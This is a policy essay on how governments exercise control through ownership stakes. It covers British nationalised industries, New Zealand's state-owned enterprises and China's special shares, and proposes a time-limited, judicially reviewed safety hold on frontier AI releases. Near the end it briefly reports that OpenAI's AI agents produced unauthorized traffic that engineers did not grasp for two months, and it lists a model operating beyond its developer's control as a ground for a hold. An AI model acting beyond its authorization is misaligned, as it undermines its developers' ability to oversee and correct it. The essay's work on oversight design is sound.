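Britain had faced this difficulty decades earlier, in companies the state owned outright. Between 1946 and 1949 Parliament nationalised coal, the railways, electricity and gas, and put each industry under a board. Under a plan the Labour politician Herbert Morrison had set out in 1933, ministers would decide what an industry should achieve and the board would run it.

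The statutes gave ministers a formal way to overrule a board. Under the Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946, the minister could give the National Coal Board "directions of a general character" on matters that seemed to affect the national interest. The minister had to consult the board first, and the board had to obey. The board's annual report had to include the direction unless the minister judged that publication would harm national security. MPs could question the minister about the direction, and Parliament, rather than the courts, was the main check on the power.

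Ministers hardly ever used the power, according to Tutton's *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK*. They did in 1952, when the government directed the British Transport Commission to hold back a rise in passenger fares. Ministers preferred to influence the boards privately, which let them intervene often and avoid Parliament's scrutiny.

A minister who wanted coal to stay cheap in the year before an election could issue a direction, but it would appear in the board's report, and MPs could ask who would pay for the loss. If he privately persuaded the chairman instead, the board would report a loss and look badly run. The National Coal Board did have an understanding with ministers that it would not raise its prices without their agreement, though no statute required this.

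Requests worked because ministers appointed the members of the boards and could veto major spending on new equipment. But a determined chairman could resist. In March 1968 the Liberal MP Eric Lubbock told the Prime Minister that the Coal Board's chairman considered himself responsible to the nation as a whole, not to individual ministers "who may come and go" (Hansard (1968)). A direction would have bound the chairman regardless of his view.

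Later that year the Select Committee on Nationalised Industries, a group of MPs, reported on ministerial control. It concluded that ministers had done almost the reverse of what Parliament intended, giving the industries little policy guidance but involving themselves closely in management. It recommended a single ministry for the nationalised industries. In February 1969 the Prime Minister was still promising a reply "as soon as is practicable" (Hansard, 1969), and the government later rejected the proposal. In 1988 the economists John Vickers and George Yarrow similarly found that "general guidance was rarely offered but specific interventions were common" (quoted in Tutton).

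Apart from wishing to escape scrutiny, ministers had reason to avoid formal directions because the statutes allowed only general ones. A minister who wanted the Coal Board to keep a particular pit open had no formal power that clearly applied. In 1978 the government proposed a power to give specific directions, with compensation in some cases, but the plan led to no general reform.

The National Economic Development Office, a government advisory body, had suggested a different remedy in 1976. Each industry would have a policy council standing between the minister and the board. The government rejected this too. Tutton writes that committees of MPs made the industries more open to scrutiny over the years but left the private dealings between ministers and boards unresolved.

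### Written directions in New Zealand

New Zealand adopted a stricter version in its State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986, which turned government trading departments into companies and made two ministers the shareholders of each. A company's main objective is to be a successful business, and its board makes the business decisions. Each year the company and the ministers agree on a statement of corporate intent, which covers the company's objectives, scope of activities and targets.

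Ministers may change that statement, or set the dividend, by giving the board written notice. They must consult the board first, and the responsible minister must put a copy of the notice before Parliament within 12 sitting days. In Britain, publication came only with the board's annual report.

Under the act, if ministers want a company to provide an unprofitable service to the public, such as a post office in a remote town, the government must also make an agreement with the company and pay all or part of the price. The payment then appears in public accounts, where voters and MPs can see it.

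Ministers can still influence the companies privately. They send the boards yearly letters about what they expect, and under a "no surprises" policy the companies warn ministers of contentious matters. A minister may respond to such a warning by telling the board what he or she would prefer. But the Official Information Act 1982 lets people request information from both ministers and state-owned companies, subject to exceptions such as commercial confidence. The ombudsmen who handle complaints treat the Act as covering things that officials know but never wrote down.

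Court review has proved less useful. The Electricity Corporation of New Zealand, a state-owned company that generated nearly all of the country's power, ended a supply arrangement with Mercury Energy, which distributed electricity in Auckland, and Mercury asked the courts to review the decision. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, ruled that judges could in principle review the corporation's decisions because it was a public body whose shareholding ministers answered to the electorate. But it thought review of a commercial dispute about prices unlikely without fraud, corruption or bad faith, and it struck out Mercury's request for review.

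Mercury's complaint concerned a business decision by the company. Judges would have a clearer basis for reviewing a written direction from ministers, because they could compare it with the limits in the act. They enforced such a limit in 1987. The act forbids the Crown to act inconsistently with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. The New Zealand Māori Council argued that transferring government land to the new companies would put it beyond the reach of Māori claims. The Court of Appeal agreed that the transfers could not go ahead without a system to protect those claims. Review worked in that case because Parliament had given the judges a standard and the Council was willing to sue.

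### China's special management shares

China's government also takes small stakes with special rights in private companies, but few published duties govern how it uses those rights. Communist Party leaders endorsed "special management shares" in 2013 to keep control of important state media companies that took outside investors. Later, funds linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of large technology companies.

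One such stake, taken in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, came with the right to appoint one of its three directors. ECGI dates the stakes in Alibaba and Tencent to 2023 and suggests that the visible stakes may be only part of a wider network.

Weibo, a social media company listed in New York and Hong Kong, told investors that a state-backed holder of 1% of one subsidiary could appoint a director there and veto certain decisions about content and financing. The public knows of the veto because securities rules require listed companies to describe such risks. No published Chinese law sets out when the holder may use the veto, how quickly it must decide or whether it must give reasons, and Weibo has no obvious court in which to contest a veto.

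It is hard to tell how much these shares matter. The Cyberspace Administration can already order a company to remove content or suspend an app, so it hardly needs a veto to stop something. But a director inside the company may learn of plans earlier and can influence them before anyone issues an order. ByteDance has said the stake has no bearing on its business outside China. The share register shows only who owns the shares, so outsiders can't use it to check such claims. Of all these arrangements, the Chinese shares leave the least public record of what officials asked for.

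### Why duties drive officials to the phone

The main weakness of attaching duties to a formal power is that officials can avoid the duties by not using the power. Suppose an official values stopping something at 40 points. A formal veto always works, but she subtracts 10 for the burden of writing reasons, answering questions and perhaps defending a lawsuit. An informal phone call works four times out of five, and she subtracts 1 for the effort. The veto is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to her and the call 0.8 × 40 − 1 = 31, so she phones.

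If stopping it were worth 100 to her, the veto would be worth 90 and the call only 79, so she would use the veto. In general, she phones when F − c > (1 − p)V, where F is the burden of the formal act, c the burden of the call, p the chance that the call works and V the value to her of getting her way. Each new duty raises F, and the formal acts that remain will tend to be the most serious and the easiest to defend. An official who wants to help a political friend can't publish the real reason, so F is very high for her and she will phone whatever the stakes.

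The duties are still useful, because a company that refuses a private request can make the official choose between giving up and taking a formal act, with reasons and review. The formula also suggests that it would help to make the formal act less burdensome, make the private request more burdensome, or make the company freer to refuse.

Officials are more likely to use a formal power that is quick and fits the case. Belgium's representatives could suspend a particular decision on the day the board made it, and the minister had to give reasons only later. Britain's ministers had a power that covered few of the things they wanted to do. Long comment periods would push officials towards informal phone calls, while requiring a short statement of reasons afterwards discourages them much less from acting openly.

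Disclosure discourages private influence. New Zealand's information law does this to some extent, but only if somebody suspects that a conversation took place and asks about it. Requiring officials to record every request would help further, but it would depend on them writing down calls they made in order to leave no record.

A company's freedom to refuse depends on what else the officials control. British ministers, for example, appointed the people they were trying to persuade. Britain changed this when it privatised its utilities in the 1980s and 1990s, by putting fairly independent regulators between ministers and the companies. Two energy regulators from the early years told Tutton that ministers had not interfered significantly. This is modest evidence, since regulators have reason to remember themselves as independent.

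The arrangement came under strain in the mid-2000s, when the government wanted more renewable electricity, which was then expensive, while the energy regulator, Ofgem, saw its main duty as protecting consumers. Ministers did not want to admit that their policy would raise bills. In 2010 Parliament openly resolved the conflict by changing Ofgem's statutory duties. Tutton recommends an independent agency for any future state-owned utility, with a public brief that ministers seldom change, but he warns that this would guarantee nothing when a decision is politically unpopular.

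An agency of that kind would help less if the same officials could still threaten a company with export controls or the loss of government contracts, or if the company preferred a private request. A British board that took the blame for a minister's decision had some reason to want a formal direction, but an AI developer might rather delay a model quietly than have the government announce that it was dangerous. OpenAI objected publicly to the limits on GPT-5.6 in June 2026 but complied without a formal order. When both sides prefer privacy, rival developers and the public will learn of a request only if the company, as well as the officials, has a duty to disclose it.

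## A design for AI: act at once, justify within a deadline

Officials will use a formal power, and accept its duties, only if it is almost as quick as a phone call. A hybrid design, which keeps the government's ownership rights but attaches administrative duties to their use, should therefore impose most of those duties after the decision. The design below does this for a safety hold. It assumes the government has a golden share in a frontier AI developer, and that the share's terms cover training runs and internal use as well as releases.

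Most parts of this design already exist, some of them in aviation and nuclear safety orders and in Belgium's golden share. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes several others. It recommends an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer, with authority to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. That supervisor would work under a contract with the company and be paid from a pool that all the developers fund, whereas this design applies similar rules to a government shareholder. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the record-keeping they recommend.

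The combination is new and untested. So are the time limits, which are round numbers chosen to make the steps concrete.

| Element | Rule in the design | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Officials may act only on evidence of a listed danger | European golden-share rulings; the published list of Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Immediate effect | The hold binds the company as soon as it arrives | US aviation and nuclear safety orders |
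| Reasons | Officials explain themselves to the company in writing within three days | Belgium's decree; the three days are new |
| Public summary | Officials publish it within seven days, without the secrets | Rosenbacke and colleagues; New Zealand's rule that ministers put their directions before Parliament |
| Later comment | Anyone may comment for 14 days after the summary | US interim final rules |
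| Automatic expiry | The hold ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it, once, by up to 90 days | The short emergency stop of Rosenbacke and colleagues, which only an independent body could extend; the judge is new |
| Fast court review | The company can sue at once, and the court rules within 30 days | US law on licences for speech; the 30 days are new |
| Register of contacts | The government and the company each log every contact between them about the company's models | New, though New Zealand's information law does part of the job |

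### A hold from the first evening to its expiry

The list of grounds has to be narrow enough to restrain officials and broad enough to cover a danger that nobody foresaw. An AI list could follow the Belgian decree and name harms instead of the methods of causing them. The harms could be mass casualties, the failure of an essential service such as power, hospitals or payments, and a model operating beyond its developer's control. The model that talks bank employees into handing over passwords would qualify as a threat to an essential service if testers showed that it could work against many banks at once. A company's refusal to sign a government contract would not qualify on any of these grounds.

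In the weekend case, an official signs a one-page hold on Friday evening. It names the model, the ground for the hold and the test result, and forbids Monday's release. By Monday evening she must send the company her full reasons, including how the testers ran the test and what change to the model would end the hold. She must also say whether officials know of a rival's model with the same ability and, if so, why they have not restricted it. This last requirement, which is also new, would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic said that other companies' models shared the weakness for which the government had restricted Anthropic's.

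By the following Friday she publishes the summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose telling the public that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and what happened. The evidence would stay confidential, as would the names of people who objected, so that junior staff could disagree without suffering for it. Officials who withheld anything else would have to say why and for how long. A hospital could learn from such a summary that testers had found a serious hacking ability in a new model, but not how to trigger it.

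Outsiders then have two weeks to comment. US agencies that act first and ask for comments later have often failed to answer them, so in this design officials can't apply for an extension until they have answered the main comments. If they don't apply, or the judge refuses, the company may release the model on day 30.

The register runs continuously and covers holds and all lesser requests. Each entry gives the date, the people involved, the model and what the official asked for. The company keeps its own log in case officials leave a call out of theirs. Auditors compare the two logs and ask for an explanation of any contact that appears in only one. If both sides want to hide a conversation, both logs will omit it, and only a whistleblower or a later leak could expose it. Penalties for a false log would help, but the register would catch careless or one-sided pressure much better than collusion.

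The government could write much of this into the share, as it wrote a list of protected decisions into U.S. Steel's charter. A charter can define the grounds for a hold and make the hold lapse if officials miss a deadline, so the company could go ahead without asking a court. It can't easily give rights to outsiders. A security researcher whose comment officials ignored would have no contract to enforce, and no charter can require federal judges to rule within 30 days. Those rights and court deadlines need a statute, which should also name a holder other than the President, because the APA doesn't cover the President's own decisions. Until Congress passes one, a share that requires grounds, reasons, expiry and a register would be a large improvement on a share with none of them.

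### When acting first is worth the extra mistakes

Officials who act before they have heard the company will sometimes stop a model that they should have let through. Whether that is worth it depends on six quantities:

- h, the expected harm for each day that the model is available while officials follow the full procedure;
- D, the number of days that the full procedure takes;
- e₁, the chance of a wrong hold if officials act first;
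- e₂, the chance of a wrong hold if they finish the procedure first;
- c, the cost of a wrong hold for each day it lasts;
- W, the number of days until someone corrects a wrong hold.

If officials act first, they prevent the harm during the procedure but make more mistakes, at an expected cost of e₁cW. If they finish the procedure first, the public bears the danger for D days and officials still make a few mistakes, at an expected cost of hD + e₂cW. Acting first is therefore better when

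hD > (e₁ − e₂)cW.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would do $50 million of damage a day, so h is $5 million. The full procedure takes 120 days, acting first raises the chance of a wrong hold by 0.2, and a wrong hold costs $20 million a day.

| Days until a wrong hold ends (W) | Harm avoided by acting first (hD) | Cost of the extra mistakes | Better choice |
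|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | $600 million | $1,460 million | Full procedure first |
| 150 | $600 million | $600 million | Equal |
| 30 | $600 million | $120 million | Act first |

Only the speed of correction differs between the rows; the danger, the officials' judgement and the cost to the company stay the same. If wrong holds last a year, acting first is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about $12 million a day, but if a court ends them within a month, the threshold falls to $1 million a day. A government that wants a fast veto should therefore also want fast review of it, a point supporters of ownership rarely mention when they praise how quickly a shareholder can act.

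With W at 30, waiting is also cheaper than acting first if officials can finish the full procedure in fewer than 24 days, because 24 × $5 million equals the $120 million that the extra mistakes would cost. A hurried hearing would catch fewer mistakes than a 120-day one, so the limit is lower in practice. If it caught half as many, the limit would be 12 days. In the weekend case, nobody is in danger until Monday, so the official could hear the company's side on Saturday and sign on Sunday evening, provided the company promised not to release the model early.

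The condition treats harm as a steady daily amount, which fits a model that customers use through the company's website. If the developer publishes the model's weights, strangers will copy them on the first day and nobody can get them back, so a one-day delay may do as much harm as a 120-day delay. The case for acting first is then far stronger than the formula implies. The case is far weaker if a rival already sells a model with the same ability, because the hold would prevent very little harm. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, h was close to zero for the export controls of June 2026.

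The formula includes fast review only as a benefit, but a judge who has 30 days may also lift a justified hold. If judges wrongly lifted one justified hold in ten on day 30, the danger would return for the remaining 90 days of the procedure, adding 0.1 × $5 million × 90 = $45 million to the cost of acting first. Acting first would still be clearly better with these numbers. With a more dangerous model or a less careful judge, the mistakes of fast review could become the larger problem.

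The formula also treats the number of holds as fixed, but officials will probably use holds more often if they are easy to impose. A developer that fears a wrong hold may also invest less or run fewer tests that could provoke one. There have been too few holds on AI models to estimate e₁ or e₂.

The formula also leaves out the time before officials know that anything is wrong. Citing a UN scientific panel, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The power to impose an instant hold would not have helped during those two months.

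### A minister, a regulator or trustees

The government also has to decide which person or body may use the share. A cabinet minister can decide quickly, and voters can hold the President responsible for the decision. But a minister usually has other business with the company. According to Verret, the task force that oversaw the 2009 rescue of the carmakers included the Energy Secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, so an official who set pollution rules for cars also helped supervise the government's investment in General Motors.

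A regulator with technical staff would understand a test result better, but ownership can distort its work. Verret reports that when a federal regulator was running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, its instructions were to prioritize lower monthly payments for households, even at the risk of losing the government's stake. That may have been good policy in a recession, but the people who chose it were not acting mainly as safety supervisors.

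Independent trustees are the usual remedy for both problems. In January 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York handed the government's controlling stake in the insurer AIG to three trustees, who held it for the Treasury's benefit until the company's refinancing two years later. The trustees had the votes, but the Federal Reserve was still AIG's lender. In March 2009 a newspaper quoted AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, as saying that "everything we do, we do in partnership with the Federal Reserve" (quoted in Verret's article). A company that depends on a lender will listen to it, whoever votes the shares. A frontier developer that depends on export permission or defence contracts would be in much the same position.

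In 2009, members of Congress introduced the TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act in both chambers to make the arrangement general. It would have put the government's stakes in rescued companies into trusts under independent trustees, as a buffer against political pressure, but Congress never passed it. By contrast, law professor Emma Coleman Jordan proposed that rescued companies have "public directors" on their boards who would answer directly to the government. Verret criticizes her plan and considers how far well-designed trusts could limit political interference.

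His own best example shows how much government pressure a trust would fail to stop. In late 2008 the head of Bank of America, Ken Lewis, considered backing out of his agreement to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Officials from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury pressed him to go ahead, and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, threatened to have him fired if he didn't. The government's shares in the bank carried no ordinary voting rights, so a trustee holding them would have had no such votes to withhold from Paulson. A register of contacts would at least have recorded the threat.

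In *The Government Shareholder*, written in 2010 after the crisis had helped raise the federal portfolio to $959 billion, Templin proposes more than a trust. He wants an independent authority to make and manage the government's investments. Ethical walls would separate it from the agencies that regulate the same companies, and it would act as a prudent investor seeking the highest return.

These principles suit a stake whose purpose is to share wealth. The third is a serious obstacle for a stake meant to control safety, because a trustee who has to maximize returns should vote against holding back a profitable model. Templin does allow for "social investments", whose return is how far they achieve a social goal, and a golden share for safety could count as one. But its return would be the disasters it prevented, which nobody can measure and report.

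Another problem is that the ethical wall bars trustees from talking to the government's AI testers, which leaves them unable to judge whether a model is dangerous. One solution, which is not Templin's, is to let information through the wall in one direction only. Testers could send results to whoever holds the veto, but nobody on the investment side could tell the testers what a bad result would cost the fund.

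The commission in the Sanders bill would combine all of these roles. According to a summary of the U.S. Senate bill, one of the commission's seven seats is reserved for an expert in AI safety and one for public safety. The others go to a chair, a vice chair and representatives of labour, privacy and fund management, so the two safety members could easily be outvoted. *An End to AI Competition?*, by American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, says that the commission's representatives would sit on the boards of competing companies with a common agenda, although federal antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors. It also predicts that the other directors would change their positions for fear of government retribution. This second worry would apply to any public director whose employer also regulates the company.

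Kahan and Rock doubt that even dedicated trusts would control political interference, and they don't expect court review to do so either. Their doubts therefore apply to the design's judge as well as its trustees. However, they had in mind cases brought by other shareholders, who would have to show that politics motivated an ordinary business decision such as closing a plant. A judge reviewing a hold would have an easier task, because she could compare the evidence with a listed ground. Their doubt remains justified for political pressure that never results in a formal act.

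### What the President's power to dismiss officials leaves possible

An independent holder of public shares also became harder to create after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute let him remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

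Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame. He cited Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* to show that insulating an agency from the President tends to give Congress more control over it. Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent.

Senator Sanders had introduced his bill 11 days earlier, and it protected commissioners from dismissal in nearly the same words. A court that followed *Slaughter* would probably strike out only that protection, since Roberts noted that the Court had usually done this in earlier cases. The President could then dismiss any commissioner at will, and the commission would still vote half the shares of every large American AI company. The bill's supporters may prefer that to no commission, but the commission would have little independence from the President, despite the word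 "Independent" in its name.

The justices left some room for independence. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and mentioned the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University among the bodies Congress has chartered. He also declined to rule on the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, a companion case, the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. According to DLA Piper (2026), the majority placed the Federal Reserve among the entities that don't exercise executive power. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause to dismiss Cook, so the limits of this exception are uncertain.

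Trustees for AI shares might claim similar treatment. Roberts linked the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the President did not fully control. Templin notes that the federal government owned a fifth of the Second Bank, so there is some precedent for public shares in an institution outside the President's full control. The comparison is reasonable for trustees who collect dividends for the public, but weak for trustees who stop an AI release, because Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties".

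The government could answer that a golden share's power comes from the company's charter and not from a mandate of Congress, but it might use the same argument to escape the APA. If judges treat a veto as the management of property, the trustees have a stronger claim to independence and the company has a weaker claim to notice and reasons. The reverse is true if judges treat it as public power. Congress can require notice and reasons in either case, but it can't be sure of protecting the trustees' independence.

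For this reason the design relies more on deadlines and on judges, whom the President cannot dismiss, than on an independent holder. It would probably work best if a named official in the department that tests AI models had the veto and signed the holds, and a judge decided on any extension. The official would answer to the President, as *Slaughter* seems to require. If the government also wants a financial stake, trustees could hold it as non-voting shares, where a challenge to their independence would matter least for safety.

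The closed list of grounds has also become more important. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarizes a separate opinion in which Justice Gorsuch urged the Court to enforce other limits on executive power more strictly, including the major questions doctrine and the rule against vague laws. A veto "in the national interest" would be an obvious target. The firm also expects policy to swing more between administrations, and a fixed list would at least keep a new President's officials from inventing grounds.

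### Four objections

A public summary might help attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record of a decision also describes a weakness, and they leave open exactly where to draw the line, but they hold that officials may classify the content of a record and never its existence. Publishing does little harm when the model is unreleased, since an attacker who reads that testers found a dangerous ability still can't use the model. It is riskier when the model is already on sale, because customers may have copies of its answers or know which tricks work. Officials could remove the model on the Friday and still wait the full seven days to publish. Keeping a hold secret for longer would also let the officials and managers who knew about it trade shares on the news.

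The second objection is that litigation will bring back the delay. Developers with billions at stake will sue, and AIG's former chief executive kept the government in court for years over a single rescue. Under this design, though, a lawsuit doesn't suspend the hold unless a judge orders it. The judge considers only whether the evidence available to officials met the listed ground, along with their reasons and answers to comments. Any delay the company requests is added to the 30 days, so it gains nothing by stalling.

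Officials might still write 200 pages of defensive reasons, as agencies do for rules, but they have only three days to do so. Accuracy is likely to suffer, because a judge with a month and no technical staff will often defer to officials. Review will then correct fewer errors than the 30-day period suggests, and the break-even condition depends on that correction. Independent technical advisers would help, if the court can find some who don't work for a competitor.

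Officials could also renew holds without end. A temporary power tends to become permanent when the people who hold it also decide whether to renew it, and a company that depends on their goodwill may never object. A judge therefore has to approve the extension even if the company doesn't sue. American labour law has a precedent in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets the government ask a federal court to stop a strike that endangers national health or safety, but only for 80 days, after which the workers may strike again. The design allows one extension of up to 90 days, for a total of up to 120, the length of the full procedure in the example. By then officials must either have completed that procedure and issued a lasting order or end the hold. They may not use the same evidence for a new hold on a renamed version of the model.

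The United States has no AI licensing law, so nobody could issue the lasting order, and a model that was still dangerous on day 121 would go on sale unless its developer agreed to hold it back or Congress acted. Four months is at least long enough for Congress to consider the evidence, whereas the British Parliament had one Saturday for its steel bill. Anyone who thinks Congress would fail to act even then has a reason to prefer a longer limit, though that would also make mistaken holds last longer.

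The last objection is that the state may profit from a release. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder has a reason to raise the companies' returns. The backers of the Sanders bill expect its fund to be worth $7 trillion and its 5% payout to give each American more than $1,000 a year. If a hold on a leading model cut the value of the fund by 2%, the next year's payments would fall by $7 billion, about $20 a person. Stopping a serious cyberattack would be worth that loss, but voters would notice the smaller payment and not the attack it had prevented.

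A veto with no financial stake, like the one in U.S. Steel, removes the direct conflict of interest for the official who holds it, but not for the President, who oversees both that official and any fund. The duties on holds don't help much here either, because a government that wants the money will not impose a hold, and nobody has to give reasons for not imposing one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to also record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. They point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. In the hybrid design, an official who received a test result that met a listed ground and let the release go ahead would have three days to put her reasons in the register. She could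 avoid that duty by never asking for the results, so outside testers would need a right to send them to her without being asked and to have their arrival date entered in the register.
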